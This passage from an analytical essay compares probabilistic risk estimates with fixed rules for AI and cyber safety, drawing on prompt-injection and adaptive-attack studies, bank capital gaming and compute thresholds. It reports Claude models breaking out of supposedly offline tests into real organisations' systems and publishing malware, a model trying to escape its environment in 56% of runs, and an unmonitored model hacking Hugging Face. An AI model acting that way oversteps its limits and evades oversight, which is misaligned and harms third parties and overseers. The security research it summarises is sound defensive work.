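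In computer security, the inputs became outdated even faster. SaferAI's December 2025 risk models link expected damage to an AI's scores on the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

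*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
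| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive said they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound, but a small sample is enough to show a change. A second evaluator, Irregular, found a similar jump. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any task in the top category.

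These results don't show how much damage criminals will do, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. But they do cast doubt on particular inputs, such as the 200 attempts a year that SaferAI's ransomware model assumes for a gang with about $1 million. At $168 each, 200 attacks like those on Zero Energy would cost about $34,000 in model usage. If a gang could get such an AI model without its safeguards, its budget would no longer explain why it stopped at 200. Murray and colleagues designed their risk models so that an analyst can enter new benchmark scores as AI improves, but only up to the benchmarks' maximum scores.

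A developer who changes an agent can sometimes reuse part of the evidence gathered before the change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this for two checks that refuse a risky command and let the agent try something else. Records of 7,200 sessions without such a check were not enough to decide whether either check was acceptable, because they contained nothing about how the agent behaves after a refusal. The researchers then reran only the sessions that each check would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the system. They reached the same decisions as a live test with about half as many calls to the agent.

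Reusing records of past sessions works because most of each session stays the same. A new model may act differently from the first step, leaving little of the record to reuse. A risk estimate can also become outdated when the model changes. Whenever a developer releases a more capable model, it could treat the old estimate as void until it has measured the most important inputs again.

### A narrow interval around 12.8%

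Analysts estimate the probability of some disasters without any trials or accident records to draw on. A calculation from June 2026 puts the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval would be impressively narrow even for a forecast of next year's car crashes, and it is harder to justify for an event that has never happened.

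The calculation adds up the probabilities of six routes to disaster, such as an AI that deceives its developers or one that resists being switched off. For each route, the analysts took a starting probability from published expert opinion and multiplied it by the chance that each safeguard fails. They gave every input a lowest, most likely and highest value, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 draws. The interval covers the middle 90% of the results.

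The simulated range is narrow mainly because the simulation drew each input separately, so high values for some inputs partly cancel low values for others when it adds up the routes. If six equally large routes vary independently, the total varies only 1/√6, or about 41%, as much as it would if they all rose and fell together. Real errors are likely to be shared, because experts who are too optimistic about controlling a deceptive AI are probably too optimistic about switching one off, and several of the routes depend on the same alignment techniques.

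In the analysts' sensitivity test, the total fell to 8.2% when they set the starting probabilities of all six threats to their low values, and rose to 17.9% when they used the high values. Changing one group of inputs together therefore moved the total well outside the interval. The experts whose opinions went into the calculation disagreed far more than that. Estimates for similar scenarios have ranged from about 5% to 80%.

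Running the simulation a million times would not help, because every run uses the same six routes, safeguards and ranges. The interval shows how much the answer varies if the model's structure is right and the errors in its inputs are independent. It leaves out the chance that the structure is wrong, as an estimate of the risk of a reactor meltdown does if the analyst forgot about tsunamis. The 12.8% figure is best treated as a summary of some published opinions, with an uncertainty at least as wide as the disagreement among the people who held them.

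The usual reply is that a rough estimate may still be better than an unstated one, because anyone who approves a release has already acted on some view of the risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $2 billion and a disaster would cost $2 trillion (both figures invented). Release pays on average only if the chance of disaster is below

$2 billion ÷ $2 trillion = 1 in 1,000.

A committee that approves the release without discussing probabilities is acting as if the chance were lower than that. If it had to write down its estimate, others could ask for evidence, and 500 clean tests would not be enough to support it.

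A rough estimate can also be enough. If the experts' figures run from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, they disagree by a factor of ten, but all of them are above the limit and the committee should refuse release. If the figures run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the committee can't decide from them, and averaging them would hide that. It then needs a better test or a rule for what to do when it doesn't know whether the risk is above the limit.

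Demanding numbers can also produce bad ones. Zamalloa-Chion, who wants very strict limits on the risk from AI, worries that regulation will lead to "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 made the shuttle look safer than giving no number would have. It became useful only after the loss of Challenger, when Feynman compared it with the engineers' figure.

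## What attackers do to estimates and to rules

Attackers change their methods when they meet a defence, unlike a reactor pump, which fails the same way whether or not an engineer has estimated its failure rate. In September 2025, The Economist and Simon Willison disagreed about whether engineers' methods still work against attackers.

The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’* compares AI developers with engineers in Victorian England, who could not be sure of their iron's quality and so built bridges stronger than necessary. Language models are also unreliable, because their output is partly random, and the article recommends planning for this with "safety margins, risk tolerance and error rates". A firm might use a more powerful model than a task requires, because the best models are harder to trick. It might also cap the number of queries a model takes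 from outside sources, setting a lower cap where a malicious query could do more damage.

Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agreed with this as a way to build software on language models, but not as a way to secure it. He replied that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that get through. He would instead remove one of the trifecta's three conditions, usually the agent's ability to send data out.

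Redundancy works for bridges because separate parts rarely fail together. If three safeguards each miss 1% of faults independently, all three miss only one fault in a million. But an attacker can search for an input that all three miss. If an input that gets past one safeguard usually gets past the others, the combined miss rate is close to 1%, and someone who keeps trying will get through. The Economist also advises developers to make systems fail safely, for example by limiting which secrets an AI can reach. That advice doesn't depend on safeguards failing independently, and Willison would presumably accept it.

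### When successful attacks attract more attempts

In the invented email agent example, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 63% for 200 attempts and 99% for 1,000. Better safeguards that cut the success rate to 0.1% would bring the second figure back down to 63%. The firm can choose its safeguards, but other people choose *n*. At 320 attempts a year the expected loss equals the $80,000 benefit, and at 1,000 it is $250,000.

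Attackers are likely to try more often once attacks pay. Suppose that each success attracts *k* extra attempts the following year, because the attacker comes back or tells others. The number of attempts then settles at

200 ÷ (1 − 0.005*k*).

| Extra attempts per success | Attempts a year in the long run | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
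| 100 | 400 | $100,000 | −$20,000 |
| 150 | 800 | $200,000 | −$120,000 |
| 200 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

In the last row, each success leads on average to at least one more, so in practice the firm would switch the agent off. With 100 extra attempts per success, the agent loses money even though the firm measured the success rate correctly.

Leaving out the attackers' reaction can also make a safeguard look less valuable than it is. If the firm halves the success rate, the estimated loss halves when the number of attempts is assumed to be fixed. But if each success attracts 100 extra attempts, the number of attempts also falls, from 400 to 267, and the loss drops by two thirds.

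Assuming independence can make an estimate too high or too low. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. The attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower probably because the model was easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others, so many of the later attempts had almost no chance of succeeding.

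Email agents could differ in the same way. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time against half of the agents and never against the other half, the average success rate would still be 0.5%, but the overall chance of a breach within 200 attempts would be 43% instead of 63%. A firm with a vulnerable agent would face an 87% chance of a breach and an expected loss of $100,000, so the average success rate would be a poor guide for either kind of firm.

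### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop planted instructions and others to stop users from extracting harmful answers. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For one model trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. Even against the most effective filter, 71% of attacks succeeded.

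Human testers did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and together they beat every defence they faced. On a selection of the same scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues think fixed tests mislead because designers often build a defence around known attacks and then test it on similar ones. This overfitting does more harm in security than in ordinary prediction. A weather model overfitted to past years is still right on many days, but an attacker will choose the cases that a defence handles badly.

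In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences against inputs altered to fool a machine-learning system, although the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. A developer's own adaptive test is therefore weaker evidence than an outsider's, even if the developer is honest, because people who have built a defence may not see how to break it.

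A rate above 90% is not a forecast of how often criminals will succeed. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's own confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with far fewer resources, which used a language model to rewrite each attack six times and learned only whether it had worked. Against a small OpenAI model protected by a filter called PIGuard, the success rate rose from zero on the standard fixed attack to 28%. With the same filter on a more resistant Google model, it rose from zero to 4.6%.

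The competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* produced much lower success rates, from 0.5% to 8.5%. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, and 8,648 of their roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. The competition's success rate was a share of all attempts, including people's clumsy first tries, while Nasr and colleagues mostly counted how often an attack succeeded after a long search. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model in the competition, but participants still found at least one working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. A firm expecting a few opportunistic attacks needs the rate per attempt, while a firm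 that holds something worth a long effort needs to know how often a long search finds an attack that works.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. Multiplying attempts by a constant rate would therefore have predicted the total fairly well, which supports that part of the email calculation. At a success rate of 0.5%, the roughly 12,000 attempts on the most resistant model would have produced about 60 successes. Attacks on it were still succeeding at the end, which gives no reason to hope that attackers will run out of ideas. For several models, the success rate also rose for a while, possibly because someone had found a method that others could reuse.

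Participants had advantages that criminals usually lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent's response before submitting anything for judgement. The organisers therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But those rates are averages that include many failures by less successful participants, while a few skilled people found a disproportionate share of the successful attacks. A skilled criminal could therefore exceed the average even with less information.

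One successful attack can also expose many firms. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked 44% to 81% of the time when the organisers tried them on other models. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A risk model that treats breaches at different firms as independent will give the right average number of breaches if its success rate is right, but it will underestimate the chance that many firms are breached in the same month.

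In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) saw the results of Nasr and colleagues as a strong argument for Meta's Agents Rule of Two and doubted that reliable defences would appear soon.

### The debate over terrorism risk

Terrorism researchers had already argued about whether to assign probabilities to the actions of people who react. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security ranked biological threats using event trees like those used for nuclear reactors. Its analysts treated a terrorist's choice of weapon or target as a chance event and asked experts to estimate its probability. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies criticised the method and urged the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

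Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2011 that experts' estimates of the probability of an attack can mislead even if the experts are unbiased and perfectly calibrated. They reasoned that attackers research their options before they decide, so they act on information the defender doesn't have. A defender's estimate can therefore be correct given what the defender knows and still be a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

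An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A firm has 100 systems, and its experts correctly judge that each has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. An attacker who picks one system at random succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who can examine all 100 first will attack one that has a flaw, if there is one, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 63%.

The same information also changes how much safeguards reduce risk. If the firm makes half of the systems perfectly secure, the risk from the random attacker halves, but the risk from the attacker who looks first falls only from 63% to 39%.

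In 2010, Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the use of probabilistic methods to assess terrorism risk. They thought no single method was likely to be adequate in such a new field, but that event trees were useful alongside other methods. A probability of attack can express how unsure the defender is about the terrorists' plans, without implying that terrorists choose at random. Alternatives such as game theory, which works out each side's best response to the other, also require demanding inputs, because the analyst must specify what the terrorists want and what they know.

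The example partly supports both sides. An analyst who knows that attackers can examine every system will calculate 63% with ordinary probability theory, so the method can account for attackers who search. But the analyst has to think of including the search and then estimate how thorough it will be. SaferAI's ransomware model, for instance, holds defences fixed and doesn't connect the number of gangs to their profits. Brown and Cox recommended choosing measures that work reasonably well under different assumptions about what attackers know. In the example, the firm could store less valuable data on every system, which would limit the damage whichever one the attacker chooses.

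### Policies enforced outside the model

Some defences use a separate program to check every action the agent proposes against a written policy, without trying to recognise attacks. The program blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow, so an attacker who has fooled the model still has to get past the program. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such program, Progent, on a small open model in three simulated workplaces. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs.

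| Simulated application | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The result is encouraging, but the test was small. Attacks on email and calendar tasks failed even without a defence, so only two applications provide evidence about Progent. Narisetty and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, written by hand. On average it did worse than the fixed attack, probably because the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. The low figure may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to Progent. The researchers also develop security tools of this kind, though they are open about the limits of their test. They leave two harder attacks for later work, one that a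 computer optimises with full access to the model, and one that achieves its aim using only actions the policy permits.

Ma and colleagues ran a larger test, with ten defences and five models. Their adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on a small OpenAI model, so 2.6% is not an upper limit. Policies outside the model still stopped attacks much better than filters did, especially when a user left the choice of action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With the PIGuard filter, attacks succeeded 54% of the time on these open-ended requests and 17% when the user said exactly what to do. With three of the four outside policies, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on every kind of request. Four of the researchers had also helped to design one of those policies, and two of those four had worked on another. A firm that relies on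 a filter could reduce its risk by requiring users to name the action they want.

Blocking actions makes an agent less useful. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. Ma and colleagues found a smaller loss of usefulness with Progent, at most seven percentage points when nobody was attacking. CaMeL, the policy that protected best overall, reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

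Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed policy can avoid this trade-off. In their example, someone emails a request for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. An attacker can exploit an agent that acts on such statements by making a false one, but an agent that may not act on them will ignore genuine approvals. In their tests, an adaptive attack on an email assistant succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for fixed attacks.

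The argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent can't check whether the statement is true. If a firm let the agent look up approvals in a system that outsiders can't write to, the agent could avoid both errors. Where no such check exists, the argument shows that securing the agent makes it less useful, not that securing it is impossible. For example, an agent that can't send mail won't leak any, but somebody else will have to send the replies.

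Even a policy that blocks every forbidden action leaves attackers some options. Planted text can still distort a summary that a person then relies on. The policy also treats the user's input as trusted, though the user may unknowingly paste in an attacker's text. And if the user has to approve doubtful actions, security depends on the kind of attention that Anthropic's testers mostly failed to give.

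### Mistaken facts about a system

A rule about an agent's surroundings fails if someone is wrong about them. AI companies test a model's hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off to find out what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

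In tests built by its partner Irregular, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually online, but neither company knew. In six test runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One model published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

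Anthropic found these incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The review missed some runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, so the condition for safe testing had been unmet for about six months before anyone found out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

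Attackers did not cause these mistakes, but they look for mistakes like them. Suppose a firm runs 100 agents that it believes cannot send data out, and it is wrong about two. If each of the two faces the 200 attempts in the email example, the firm should expect one or two breached agents a year, even though it followed its rule every time. The remaining risk depends on how often the firm misclassifies its own systems, which it cannot learn by measuring attack success rates.

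Such mistakes are easier to find than a new attack. An engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and repeat the attempt whenever someone changes the configuration. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner.

### Password rules and predictable people

For years, many websites required passwords to contain a capital letter, a number and a symbol. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) encouraged such rules in 2003, advised against them in 2017, and in 2025 forbade them for the government systems its standard covers. People followed the rules, but in ways that attackers could guess. In NIST's example, a person who would have chosen "password" chooses "Password1!" instead.

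Eight random characters from an ordinary keyboard can form about 6 quadrillion passwords. Someone who takes one of 10,000 common six-letter words, capitalises the first letter and adds a digit and one of 32 symbols at the end has only

10,000 × 10 × 32 = 3.2 million

to choose from. A website's strength meter might rate both passwords the same, but an attacker who knows the habit can try the second kind first.

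Rules that made people change their passwords regularly had a similar effect. In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied old accounts at an American university. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess a later one in about five tries. NIST now tells organisations to require a change only when they have evidence that someone has stolen the password.

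NIST replaced these rules with other simple rules rather than a risk model. The new rules include a minimum length and a check against lists of common and stolen passwords. The check is harder to exploit because the lists can be updated with whatever passwords people start choosing.

A firm's rules for AI agents may also create habits that attackers can exploit. Meta suggests letting an email agent write freely to trusted recipients. An attacker who learns of this rule has a reason to take over a trusted recipient's account. A rule that removes the agent's ability to send mail doesn't have this weakness, because knowing about it doesn't help the attacker get around it.

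### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Even so, a statistical model can sometimes predict what attackers will do better than a simple rule does. A large organisation has far more known flaws in its software than it can fix at once. FIRST, an international association of security teams, says that firms typically fix between 5% and 20% of them a month. Many firms decide which to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A typical rule is to fix everything rated 7 or higher.

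FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days, whereas the severity score does not predict attacks. The model learns from records of real attacks. Its inputs include the flaw's age, who makes the software and whether attack code is publicly available. FIRST updates the estimates daily.

FIRST compared the two approaches on the 139,473 flaws published by the start of October 2023. Its sensors and partners detected attackers using 3,852 of them that month.

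| Policy | Flaws to fix | Attacked flaws caught | Share of fixes that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or higher | 80,024 (57%) | 3,166 (82%) | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or higher | 3,735 (2.7%) | 2,435 (63%) | 65% |

The severity rule caught 731 more of the attacked flaws but required about 76,000 more fixes, or roughly 100 for each extra attacked flaw caught. Few organisations could do that much work. If a firm's flaws resembled the whole list and it could fix only a tenth of them, choosing at random among those rated 7 or higher would catch about 14% of the attacked ones. EPSS caught 63% with much less work. These results are for the third version of EPSS, and FIRST released a fourth in March 2025.

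EPSS has advantages that a model of AI disasters lacks. Attackers use thousands of flaws every month, so its designers have plenty of data and soon find out when a prediction was wrong. Most attackers also want the easiest way into any of many firms, rather than to defeat the model. Using existing attack code against a popular product takes little effort, even if it is predictable. When attackers' habits change, new records reach the model. To predict attacks on its email agent this way, a firm would need similar records of attempts and successes from many other firms.

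EPSS is less useful against a spy who wants to get into one particular firm. That attacker might choose a flaw with a low score because the firm is likely to have left it unfixed, or use one that nobody else has discovered, which has no score. The comparison also omits attacks that the sensors miss. EPSS doesn't measure the damage an attack would do, so a firm still has to decide whether a flaw in its payment system with a 5% chance of being exploited matters more than a flaw in a printer with a 20% chance.

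AI may weaken some of the patterns that EPSS relies on. Publicly available attack code helps predict which flaws attackers will use, partly because writing new code takes skill and time. If AI models can write it quickly for almost any flaw, attackers will have less reason to keep to the familiar ones. EPSS's predictions would then be less accurate until it was retrained on data from the new attacks. Severity scores would stay the same however much attackers' choices changed.

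## How developers and regulated firms bend rules and models

Regulated firms and AI developers, like outside attackers, can benefit from defeating a safety rule or a risk estimate. A bank needs less capital if its own model produces a lower risk estimate, and an AI developer can release a product sooner if its own policy allows it. Bank regulators have tried both models and plain limits, and loan records show how banks responded.

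### Banks' own models under Basel II

Under Basel I, a loan to a financially weak company paid more interest than a loan to a strong one but required no more capital, so banks had a reason to keep risky loans and sell safe ones. Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to fix this by letting banks base their capital on their own estimates of default, if a supervisor approved. Regulators thought banks knew their borrowers best, and they wanted to reward banks for measuring risk well.

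Basel II rewarded banks for reporting low estimates of default risk. On its usual settings for a company loan, a bank that estimates a 1% chance of default must hold $7.39 of capital for every $100 lent. If it estimates 0.5%, it must hold $5.57, about a quarter less.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested whether German banks took advantage of this. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules. They compared the two groups using Germany's national credit register. Loans under the models had lower estimated default rates but higher actual ones. Defaults exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

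Both groups of loans went through the financial crisis during the study period. An unexpected recession would make honest estimates look too low, but it would do so for both groups. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests their loan officers knew about the risk. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it.

Other evidence shows how much latitude banks had in estimating risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, asked 32 banks to assess many of the same borrowers. If every bank had started with a capital ratio of 10%, replacing its own estimates with the median bank's would have moved the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction. The shift would have been less than one point for 22 of the banks. Honest analysts can disagree that much, so the exercise doesn't prove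 manipulation. Matthew Plosser and João Santos came closer to proving it by studying American loans that several banks had made jointly. They found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan.

A supervisor checking one bank would have trouble seeing this. Suppose a bank reports a default rate of 0.5%, the true rate is 1%, and defaults are independent. The supervisor challenges the model only if, were the reported rate correct, the chance of at least as many defaults as the bank had that year would be below 5%. The supervisor then catches the error in about 54% of years if the bank has 1,000 loans, but in only about 8% if it has 100. There is no similar yearly record for checking an AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, so an outsider who suspects the estimate is too low can only question its assumptions.

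### How banks get around a leverage limit

Optimistic risk estimates can't help a bank meet a leverage limit, because the limit counts every dollar of assets equally. But this also means that a bank at the limit can replace government bonds with risky loans without needing more capital. Michael Grill, Jan Hannes Lang and Jonathan Acosta-Smith found in 2017 that European banks close to a planned leverage limit took somewhat more risk. They estimated that the extra capital more than offset the added risk, so the limit still made highly indebted banks less likely to get into trouble.

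Banks can also hide assets on reporting days. Before it failed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion off its books at the end of a quarter by treating short-term loans as sales. This lowered its reported net leverage from 13.9 to 12.1. The public learned of it from a bankruptcy examiner two years later. Even a simple measure like leverage therefore needs auditing, although it is easier to audit than a model. Market data clearly show that other banks have shrunk their short-term lending at the end of each quarter and expanded it again days later. Regulators can reduce this by using daily averages.

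Regulators kept both tools after the crisis because each limits what a bank can gain by gaming the other. Under Basel III, a bank's highest-quality capital must be at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and at least 3% of its total exposure (roughly its assets plus some commitments). The table applies both minimums to a bank with $100 billion of assets.

| Average risk weight | Capital under the risk rule | Capital under the leverage rule | Capital required |
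|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 50% | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 80% | $4.8 billion | $3 billion | $4.8 billion |

A bank that reports an average risk weight of 20% when it should report 80% saves $1.8 billion in capital instead of $3.6 billion. A bank at 20% can take more risk without extra capital until its average weight reaches 50%. In 2017 regulators added another limit, this time on the models themselves. Once it is fully in force, a bank's own calculations cannot bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules.

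### Compute thresholds

AI laws also use a simple measure that doesn't reflect differences in risk. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and includes the compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

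Lawmakers chose computation because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. For most language models it is about

6 × number of parameters used for each word fragment × number of fragments in the training data.

In late 2023, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute covered only the largest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and no known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup>. The US government used the higher threshold in an executive order that year, which has since been revoked.

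The Chinese company DeepSeek soon showed how a capable model could stay below both thresholds. It trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

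Better algorithms explain part of this. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer needs only a tenth as much computation after 27 months, so a model trained with just under the EU threshold can perform as well as one that previously took nearly 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

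A developer can also use more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and neither law's threshold counts that computation. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2023 that developers could often cut training computation by a factor of ten if they increased the computation used for each answer by a factor of ten to a hundred.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability without repeating the larger one's training. The AI Act counts the computation used to generate such training data, but generating the answers takes far less computation than training the larger model. A New York bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

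Developers have good commercial reasons for using all of these methods, so a model below the threshold is not evidence that its developer was avoiding the law, and deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. But lying about total compute is risky, because the false figure would not match records of chips, hours and electricity.

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argued that the amount of computation should determine which models get a closer look, and that tests of the model should determine which safeguards it needs. The filter takes almost no effort to apply and spares small developers further scrutiny. It offers weak protection if regulators ignore everything below the threshold, but the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and lets a developer argue that a model above it is harmless. The Commission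 can also change the threshold, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law every year, starting by January 2027.

### OpenAI's limits on release

Banks and AI developers can't change the laws that apply to them, but developers can change their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's first, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It also set two fixed limits. The company could release a model only if every grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every grade was high or lower.

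In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these limits with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped distinguishing low from medium risk and stopped testing for persuasion, a category in which its recent models had already reached medium risk. It added categories for models that could replicate themselves or conceal what they can do. OpenAI said it would deal with political persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models.

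OpenAI's change to its release rules was smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards. But the old limit also applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so under either version OpenAI could release a dangerous model if it judged the safeguards good enough. The old version did require OpenAI to rate the remaining risk as medium or lower, on a scale it had defined beforehand.

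The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI presented the whole update as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements.

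A review titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version more sensibly organised, and better on the danger from misaligned models inside the company, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that safeguards work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework covers only specific, measurable threats. If a company decides which threats qualify, it can drop an inconvenient one without breaking any limit.

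In September 2026, OpenAI applied the new wording to Astra, which it said was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for it to be released. In tests where people tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and delayed parts of its development.

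These precautions are substantial, and refusals are only one layer. But the 2025 framework didn't specify a sufficient refusal rate, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI set a standard in advance or decided that 91.5% was enough after seeing the result. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to grade Astra medium or lower after safeguards to deploy it. It might have done so, since its own leadership made the final decision on grades.

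OpenAI has also replaced a judgement with a fixed rule. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had underestimated what an unreleased model could do, so nobody was monitoring the model when it broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so there will be pressure to make exceptions. An exception would be easier to spot than a low estimate of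 a model's abilities, at least for people inside the company.

In the same August announcement, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

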